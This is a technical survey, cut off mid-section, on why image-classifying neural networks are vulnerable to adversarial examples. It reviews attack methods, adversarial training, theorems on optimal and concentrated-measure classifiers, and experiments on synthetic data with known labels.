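# Sources of adversarial vulnerability in neural networks: data, training objectives and inductive biases

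## Adversarial examples and their possible sources

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model err, without changing the correct answer. The best-studied cases are images given to neural networks trained on labelled pictures to sort new ones into classes. These networks do well on ordinary test images, but an attacker can alter almost any image, often imperceptibly to humans, so that the network gives a confident wrong answer. Researchers have known this since 2013, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still found no consensus on why it happens. The cause might lie in the data and labels, the objective that training minimises, or biases built into the network's architecture and training procedure.

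A widely reproduced figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, starts with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The new image looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a hidden picture of a gibbon.

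### Budgets, accuracy and attacks

An input is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. The input's correct label is $y$, and the model's answer is $f(x)$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, measures the perturbation's total size, and the L-infinity norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, measures the largest change to any one value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of each colour value.

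Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget:

$$\Pr\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\big).$$

Nobody can try every $\delta$, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. For one standard CIFAR-10 network, they report 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

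The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when the network does badly on $x$. PGD holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each value, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget if a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

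The same paper put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big).$$

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training first replaces each example with the nearby input that has the highest loss. In practice, the trainer runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on every batch of images and then updates the parameters on the perturbed versions.

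### The linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples by searching for the smallest perturbation that would make a network output a chosen label. They succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. The direction of the perturbation mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable. Many of the perturbed images also fooled other networks, including some trained on a separate half of the data, so the effect could not be an accident of one training run. They suggested that the errors lie in "pockets" of very low probability, scattered so densely that there is one near every image.

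Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that networks are too linear. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, $w \cdot x$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts this sum by $w \cdot \delta$. Under an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, the attacker gets the largest shift by setting each $\delta_i$ to $\epsilon$ times the sign of its weight. If the $d$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the shift is $\epsilon m d$.

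If a linear model has 3,072 inputs with weights of +1 or −1, changing each input by 0.01 to match the sign of its weight moves the output by 30.72. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$. This is why a network can withstand random noise and still be fooled by an attack of the same size. Deep networks are not linear overall, but many consist largely of units chosen to behave linearly because that makes them easier to train. The fast gradient sign method therefore treats the gradient as if it were the weight vector and takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along its sign. It gave one CIFAR-10 network an error rate of 87.15% at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

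Whether 31 is a large shift depends on how much the output varies between natural inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that $w \cdot x$ also grows with dimension, so the shift need not grow relative to it. When they enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, a linear classifier needed about the same change per pixel to fail. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that designers initialize networks with weights that shrink like $1/\sqrt{d}$, to keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer, so the shift grows like $\sqrt{d}$ rather than $d$.

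The two results are consistent because an attack's relative effect depends on how natural inputs vary. If pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the output of the model with weights of ±1 has a standard deviation of about 14, and the attack moves it by 2.2 standard deviations. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the attack moves the output by 15.5 standard deviations. If all pixels instead vary together in the direction of the weights, the output's standard deviation is 768, and the attack moves the output by 4% of a standard deviation at any image size. Enlarged digits are closer to this second situation, since enlarging an image copies the signal along with the pixels. Tanay and Griffin also built an extreme case with two classes of image. The left half was noise in both, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier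 learned to ignore the noise, and the only way to fool it was to turn the right half visibly grey, so linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption on deep networks. Many image networks are piecewise linear, and the paper gives a way to compute exactly where the pieces begin and end along a line between two inputs. The line between an image and its adversarial version crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction, whereas both images would lie on the same piece if the linear account held literally. The gradient along the line also differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. Adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks fail because they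 are too linear. These results still leave room for the part of the explanation that says many small changes add up when they all push the output the same way. That part doesn't explain why training produces a function that so many small changes can push the same way.

### Data, objective or inductive bias

The training data may not determine which rule a model should learn. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. Inputs are strings of bits, and in all natural inputs the first two bits are equal. The true label is the first bit, but a model has learned to output the second. Both rules are 100% accurate on natural inputs, but flipping the second bit makes the model wrong, because the true label stays the same. Photographs may contain looser versions of this ambiguity in the form of non-robust features, which are faint patterns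 that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse.

The training objective may also contribute to adversarial vulnerability. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on the training examples, and Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that it does not require resistance to perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues trained on the worst-case loss instead, using the same CIFAR-10 photographs, their network reached 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at the usual perturbation budget. Accuracy on clean images fell to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training of the same design.

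Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the same data, including its architecture and optimiser. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that for most common architectures the $\sqrt{d}$ growth is already present at initialisation, so neither the data nor the training objective can be its cause, though training could in principle undo it.

The categories of data, training objective and inductive bias overlap. Adversarial training changes the objective, but it also adds labels, since it treats every point within the perturbation budget of a training example as having that example's label. Goodfellow and colleagues compared it to a learner that requests labels for new points and gets them from a rule that copies the label of the nearest known point. A penalty on large weights is part of the training objective, but it also acts as an inductive bias because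 it favours some functions over others that fit the data about equally well. Tanay and Griffin found that, on the same digits, linear classifiers trained with a weak penalty were much easier to fool than those trained with a strong one. An experiment can attribute vulnerability to one source only relative to the factors that were held fixed.

### What "complete data and labels" could mean

"Complete data and labels" can mean at least three things, and the claim that they would eliminate adversarial vulnerability is more plausible for some meanings than for others.

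It may mean unlimited, correctly labelled draws from the natural distribution. These remove every pattern that holds only by chance in a finite sample, but they don't determine how the model should treat inputs that never occur naturally, which attackers can use. In the two-bit task, both rules fit the data no matter how many draws the model sees. Gourdeau and colleagues show that for any learner on this task, averaged over the two possible true rules, at least half of natural inputs are within one bit flip of an input where the learner disagrees with the true rule. They extend the argument to distributions that give every input some tiny probability. Unlimited draws from these would eventually cover every input, but two rules can still look identical on any sample of feasible size.

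It may instead mean the correct label for every possible input, natural or not. One string with unequal bits then settles the two-bit task, and a model that matches every label makes no errors. Any remaining fragility would come from a network too small to represent the rule, or from training that failed to reach it. Nobody can supply all these labels, because there are about $10^{7398}$ different 8-bit colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, nearly all of them random noise. Many have no correct label in any useful sense. Baum and Lang, for example, reported in 1992 that the handwritten characters a learning algorithm submitted for labelling often looked meaningless to people.

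*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that may ask about points close to their natural examples. For rules of the form "yes if all of these bits are 1", on uniformly random bits, asking for individual labels helps little, because the number of examples and questions needed still grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip. Being shown a point where the model and the true rule disagree helps much more, provided that the search for such points reaches as far as the attacker can. If it does not reach that far, then for many classes of rule no amount of data guarantees robust learning on every distribution.

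Richer labels list the features present in an example ("pointed ears, whiskers, sofa") instead of only "cat". They give more information about each example without adding unnatural inputs. Where features occur in varying combinations, these labels can help a network distinguish a cat from its usual surroundings. Where two features always occur together, as in the two-bit task, their annotations also coincide, and a network can predict both from the same bit. Richer labels also change what a network has to represent. If fragility comes from superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, this change could make the network either more or less robust.

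### When an attack counts as a success

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish definitions of a successful attack that earlier papers often conflated. Under the prediction-change definition, an attack succeeds if $f(x') \ne f(x)$, where $x'$ is the perturbed input. Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if the model misclassifies the perturbed input, so that $f(x') \ne c(x')$, where $c$ is the true labelling rule. The two definitions agree when the model classifies $x$ correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the correct label, as with the panda.

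In other cases, the standards can disagree completely. A model that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust by the prediction-change standard. Conversely, suppose the correct label is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes that label for every input, so a model that has learned the rule perfectly also changes its prediction. The prediction-change standard counts each of these correct changes as a successful attack.

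Benchmarks use a hybrid that compares $f(x')$ with $c(x)$, the label of the original image, because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, perturbed points usually have no labels. The formula for robust accuracy above makes the same comparison, which is valid only if perturbations within the budget don't change the correct label. This assumption has begun to fail for the strongest models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson and colleagues, reports a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. People also misclassified many of the perturbed images that the network got wrong. Some of the network's roughly 26% error is therefore due to the attack's damage to the image rather than a fault in the model.

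The choice of definition also determines whether a perfect classifier can be vulnerable. A model that matches the true rule everywhere has no adversarial examples at any perturbation budget under the error-region definition, but under the prediction-change definition it has them wherever a natural input lies within the budget of a true class boundary.

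## Theorems about the best possible classifier

If adversarial examples came only from too little data or imperfect training, an ideal learner would have none. The usual model of an ideal learner is the Bayes classifier, which gives every natural input its most probable label and so has the lowest error that the data distribution allows. Nobody can compute it for photographs because their distribution is unknown, but theorems can show whether it would be vulnerable to adversarial examples under stated assumptions.

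### Optimal accuracy and full coverage

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, divide two-class problems into four cases, according to whether the model is a Bayes classifier and whether the data cover the whole input space. They assume a true rule that gives the more probable label wherever natural inputs occur and also labels inputs outside this region. For example, a photograph of a panda with added noise is no longer a natural input, but people still label it a panda. Inputs that show neither class, such as pure noise, are called "nonrelevant". An adversarial example must belong to the same relevant class as the original input. The data cover the space if every input is either a possible natural input or nonrelevant.

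A Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover the input space, because it agrees with the true rule on every natural input and there are no other relevant inputs.

A Bayes classifier can fail badly without full coverage. Suppose that all natural inputs lie on one straight line through a high-dimensional space, with one class on each side of a midpoint. The true boundary is the plane through the midpoint perpendicular to the line. Any other plane that crosses the line at the midpoint also classifies every natural input correctly, even if it is so tilted that it almost contains the line. If the unit vector perpendicular to the model's plane has a component of only 0.01 along the line, an input at distance 1 from the true boundary is at distance 0.01 from the model's. A step slightly longer than 0.01 towards the model's plane, almost perpendicular to the line, changes the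 model's answer but not the correct one. The two-bit task of Gourdeau and colleagues has the same structure, because natural inputs cover only half of the possible strings and both rules are optimal on them.

If coverage is full but the model is not a Bayes classifier, adversarial examples exist if some correctly classified input lies within the perturbation budget of a misclassified input of the same class. There may be no such pair, because the misclassified inputs may be surrounded by nonrelevant inputs. If coverage is also incomplete, the model can have adversarial examples both among natural inputs and outside them.

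Real image classifiers are not Bayes classifiers, and they lack full coverage. Training on unlimited photographs could at best make them Bayes classifiers. They would still lack full coverage, because the natural distribution leaves out slightly perturbed photographs, which are relevant inputs.

### An optimal classifier that relies on weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution for which every highly accurate classifier is fragile, including the Bayes classifier. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Many weak features are each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

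With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of the features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct for about 99.9% of inputs. An attacker who shifts each feature by 0.06, which is 6% of its standard deviation, moves the mean of the average to $-0.03y$, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

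The Bayes classifier also uses the strong feature, but the weak features outweigh it. In log odds, the strong feature contributes 2.9 and the weak features together contribute 18 on average. As a result, the classifier's accuracy falls from about 99.95% on natural inputs to about 0.6% after the same attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean error $a$ has robust accuracy of at most $19a$ on this distribution. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%. The factor 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of natural inputs, where an accurate classifier has to follow the weak ones. The attack raises this share to 95%, and in those inputs the weak features are wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

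The training objective determines which of these classifiers a learner ends up with. For slightly stronger weak features ($\eta = 0.04$), they proved that a standard linear classifier trained on the entire distribution has over 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Training the same classifier on the worst-case loss lowers clean accuracy to 95% and raises robust accuracy to the same level. More data wouldn't make the standard classifier robust in this setting, because it is already trained on the entire distribution.

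This result is compatible with the guarantee for Bayes classifiers with full coverage because the two define the correct label after an attack differently. The guarantee applies here, since normally distributed features can take any value and the attacked inputs could occur naturally. Tsipras and colleagues keep the original label, while Petersen and Zech use the most probable label at the new point, which is now usually the opposite one. By Petersen and Zech's definition, the attack has changed the correct answer and the classifier is right. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the same explanation for the apparent conflict between this model and its own results.

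The best classifier under attack is the adversarial Bayes classifier, which minimises error when an attacker may move each input by up to a fixed distance, the budget. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) computes it for several one-dimensional problems and finds that its boundaries are often no further than the budget from those of the ordinary Bayes classifier. In one example, inputs are numbers between −1 and 1. Those within 0.25 of zero form a rare class with 10% of the data, and all others form a common class. The ordinary Bayes classifier makes no errors without an attack, but its accuracy drops to 80% if an attacker may move each input by up to 0.125. Always answering "common" gives 90% accuracy with or without the attack, and no classifier does better under attack. A classifier that answers "rare" only between −0.125 and 0.125 also has 90% accuracy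 under attack, but 95% without it. Part of the accuracy lost in robust training may therefore be recoverable, if training can pick the better of two equally robust classifiers.

### Concentration of measure

Other theorems apply to every classifier on a broad family of distributions. They use concentration of measure, the fact that if a region takes up a fair share of a high-dimensional space, almost every point in the space lies close to that region.

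A strip that extends 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) north from the equator covers 10% of the northern hemisphere on an ordinary globe, but practically all of it on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. On this sphere, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, so 0.1 is more than five standard deviations.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a limit for classifiers from this. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The rest of the sphere is then at least half, and among regions of that size, a half-sphere gains the least area when it expands by $\epsilon$ in every direction. No other shape of boundary can protect the class better than an equator does. If the density of the class is never more than $V$ times the uniform density, a random input from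 it is misclassified or lies within $\epsilon$ of a different answer with probability at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2}.$$

For a class spread evenly over half the sphere, $V = 2$. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, at most 3 inputs in 10 million are safe.

The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, because Shafahi and colleagues compare the classifier's output on the perturbed input with the label of the original input. If the true classes are the two hemispheres, the theorem shows only that the hemispheres lie close together, which is not a fault in the classifier.

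Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition instead, so their bound depends on the classifier's error rate and is zero for a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues proved the first result of this kind in *Adversarial Spheres*. On the 3,072-dimensional sphere, the least harmful 1% error region is a cap that begins 0.042 above an equator, and 99% of points lie within 0.084 of that cap. If natural inputs were spread evenly over such a sphere, a classifier that was right 99% of the time would have an error close to almost every input.

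Images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, since each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues prove that with an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, at least a fraction $1 - U e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}/(2\pi\epsilon)$ of a class is vulnerable or misclassified, where $U$ is the highest density of the class. With $U = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this bound is 87%. The theorem is much weaker for L-infinity budgets. At the usual budget of 8/255, the bound is negative and so rules nothing out.

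The L2 bound also becomes uninformative when the data are less evenly spread. Restricting each of 3,072 values to 99% of its range multiplies $U$ by about $10^{13}$, and the bound then guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 2.1. But the true vulnerability barely changes, because the same theorem applies to the slightly smaller cube. So the bound may well be uninformative for real images even if they are no safer than evenly spread data.

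Dimension alone doesn't determine the limit. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels, the L2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly $b$, as does the length of the image. This is the theoretical counterpart of Tanay and Griffin's experiment with enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this partly to the photographs being more varied, and so having a lower maximum density, although a comparison of trained networks cannot establish the limit for all classifiers.

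### Images from a smooth generator

A more realistic assumption is that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list $z$ of $k$ independent normal random numbers into an image. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that the generator is smooth, so that moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. If no class contains more than half of the images, every classifier changes its answer within a distance of $2L$ on at least 83% of them. If $L = 1$ and a typical image has length $\sqrt{k}$, about the same as a typical $z$, this distance is 20% of the image's length for $k = 100$ and 2% for $k = 10{,}000$.

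These perturbations are on-manifold, meaning that they keep the input on the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural inputs lie. Off-manifold perturbations can be smaller, but Fawzi and colleagues give a remedy that works in principle, which is to modify the classifier so that it replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and classifies that image instead. The smallest perturbation of any kind that changes the modified classifier's answer is then at least half as large as the smallest on-manifold one. In the earlier example with data on a line, this procedure would remove the tilt.

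For a CIFAR-10 generator with $k = 100$, the bound implies that perturbations of 10% of an image's length can fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. Perturbations of only 0.02% fooled an ordinary network that often, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. The bound would therefore allow a classifier 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network, so most of the observed fragility needs another explanation.

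The theorem also implies that if people are robust to small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) adds that the argument requires different classes to be close together in the space of $z$. This condition doesn't hold when each class has a separate generator.

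Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated concentration directly from image datasets, without a generator. They searched for the region of a given size with the fewest images within the perturbation budget of it, where a classifier's errors would do the least harm. In most settings, the resulting limit was far above the robustness of the best trained models, so concentration of measure cannot be the only cause of their fragility. The limit is also optimistic because it ignores labels and so allows regions where no plausible classifier would make its errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues for this reason that realistic limits have to take labels into account.

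### From errors under noise to the nearest error

Concentration of measure also links adversarial examples to mistakes on randomly corrupted images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of an image and measure the share $\mu$ of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly

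$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\mu$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Making the distance 0.5 would require an error rate below about 1 in 3 million.

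Neural networks are not linear, but for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, most measured distances were close to the formula's predictions. The agreement is looser for individual images. One ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

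For any model, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This theorem doesn't cover the clean image, which could be much farther from an error. For example, a model that is correct everywhere within distance 5.7 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond has an error rate of about 1% under the same noise, yet the nearest error to the clean image is at 5.7 instead of 0.23. Ford and colleagues found a real exception in Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier, which resisted small perturbations better without making fewer errors under noise.

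If the formula holds approximately, even a very low error rate under noise means there is an error nearby, so we need to explain why networks make any such errors. Training on noisy images didn't remove them. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

### The distance between real classes

The inevitability theorems apply only when classes lie close together or overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked this condition by measuring the smallest L-infinity distance between images with different labels in four datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet).

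| Dataset | Closest test and training image | Closest pair within the training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Yang and colleagues proved that if classes lie at least $2r$ apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for budgets up to $r$. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from all others. In the image datasets they measured, every distance between classes is more than twice the budget, once a few duplicates and very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues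 lacks this separation because its normally distributed features are unbounded, so the two classes overlap.

The proof uses the distance to every possible member of a class, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. In high dimensions, a finite sample can look well separated even when the classes are identical. Among 50,000 images of uniform random noise with 3,072 values each, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one value, so even randomly assigned classes would look widely separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difference between samples and distributions, but argue that images close to another class must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. This argument is reasonable for photographs of recognisable objects, but it depends on what the images show as well as on the distances. Richardson and Weiss later avoided the problem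 by using synthetic images from known distributions.

### The assumptions that decide

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reconcile the two sides by asking how much of the input space the data occupy. They call data "concentrated" when they fill only a tiny volume, which is almost the opposite of the even spread that makes concentration of measure harmful. For inputs scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, they prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its inputs in a region whose volume is at most proportional to $e^{-d\epsilon}$. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this requires only about the reduction in volume that comes from shrinking the ball's radius by 1%. A small volume also doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same small region.

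Their sufficient condition also requires the classes to be separated. Nearly all of each class's inputs must lie in a set assigned to that class, and few of them may lie within $2\epsilon$ of another class's set. This is Yang and colleagues' condition with some exceptions allowed.

Pal and colleagues give an example on the same kind of sphere that Shafahi and colleagues used. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with a density that rises without limit towards it, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The unbounded density makes $V$ infinite, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound becomes useless. In 3,072 dimensions, a boundary at distance 0.2 from the fixed point classifies practically every input correctly, even when an attacker may move each input by 0.1. With the same dimension and budget, classes that each filled half the sphere left at most 3 inputs in 10 million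 safe, so the difference is due entirely to the distribution of the data.

For real images, the answer depends mainly on whether the true classes, and not just the sampled images, lie more than twice the budget apart. It also depends on what counts as the correct label of a perturbed image. If the original label remains correct and people can still recognise it, human vision is a robust classifier for that task. This is better evidence than any of the measured distances, but only for small budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misclassify some perturbed images even at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks can be more accurate than people on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use features that people ignore. A classifier could therefore match human robustness and still lose some clean accuracy.

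Training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. Pal and colleagues give no general method for constructing one from data, and Yang and colleagues' nearest-class rule requires knowing the full extent of every class. When Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially, it was robust around most of the training images, but its robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on the test images.

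## Experiments with exact labels and unlimited data

Nobody can compute the Bayes classifier for photographs, so several groups have built artificial tasks in which a formula gives the correct label and a program generates as many examples as training needs. Any adversarial vulnerability on these tasks must come from something other than wrong labels or a small, reused training set.

### Two concentric spheres

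In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a later version of *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify points drawn uniformly from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The true label depends only on a point's distance from the centre, so an attacker can move a point anywhere on its sphere without changing that label.

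Gilmer and colleagues trained one network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on 50 million points, using each point only once. It made no errors on 20 million test points. They then attacked it with a modified PGD that rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre after each step. This kept the attack on the data manifold, which in this task is the two spheres.

The attack still found errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. These errors are possible natural inputs with known labels, so gaps in the coverage of the input space cannot explain them. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack on the same kind of network found no errors.

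A perturbation of 0.18 is more than half the 0.3 gap between the classes. An attacker who may leave the sphere can move a point just 0.15 to put it halfway between the classes, where any classifier must be wrong about one of them. The experiment therefore shows that a network can misclassify points whose label is beyond doubt, but it gives little evidence about whether the network resists unrestricted attacks as well as it could.

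The same data produced a perfect classifier when the network suited the task better. Gilmer and colleagues built a "quadratic network", whose units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along some directions. After a rotation of the input into coordinates $z_i$, the network answers "inner sphere" when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1.$$

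The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Training on 50 million fresh points put all of them in this range. When trained repeatedly on the same one million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but at least 325 of its coefficients were outside the range, and each of those creates a region of errors on one of the spheres.

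A network with wrong coefficients can still have near-perfect accuracy because the coefficients average out. Suppose that half of them are 0.5 and half are 1.09, all of them wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is about 0.795 and the network classifies the point correctly. The chance of an error on a random point is far below one in a billion. But an attacker can move the point about 0.39 along the sphere, towards the coordinates with the larger coefficient. This puts 85% of the squared length in those coordinates and raises the sum above 1, so the network misclassifies the point.

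Test accuracy also doesn't show whether a network is too small. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 units has half the units it needs to classify every point correctly, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one.

Another run suggests that the training objective can also cause vulnerability. Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network at a perfect solution and continued to train it on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers. Training lowered the average loss by increasing confidence on typical points, but it raised the loss on the rare worst points, and after 1,000 steps attacks could find errors again. Cross-entropy does not always have this effect, since the quadratic network reached a perfect solution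 with the same loss when it had 50 million fresh points. Gilmer and colleagues do not say whether the run from the perfect start used fresh points or the fixed million.

For the spheres, concentration of measure limits the average distance from a random point to the nearest error at a given error rate. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and where they could measure an error rate, this distance was close to the limit. On MNIST's handwritten digits, errors are much closer than the error rate requires. A region containing 1% of the digits can lie at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit, but the average distance to an error was 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%.

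With the data and objective held fixed, the choice of architecture determined whether adversarial examples remained. This is clear evidence that inductive bias matters, but the quadratic network had an unusual advantage because it can represent only ellipsoids and the ideal boundary is a sphere. Nobody knows of an equivalent restriction for photographs.

### Face and digit images with a known Bayes classifier

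Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, applied this approach to recognisable images. They divided real photographs of faces and real handwritten digits into pairs of classes, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", and fitted a statistical model to each class. They then made 12 datasets of faces and 3 of digits entirely from new images drawn from these models. Because they knew the probability of any image under each model, they could compute the Bayes classifier.

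The model is a mixture of factor analysers. It approximates the curved data manifold of a class by many flat patches, and it generates an image from a patch as

$$x = \mu + Az + \eta.$$

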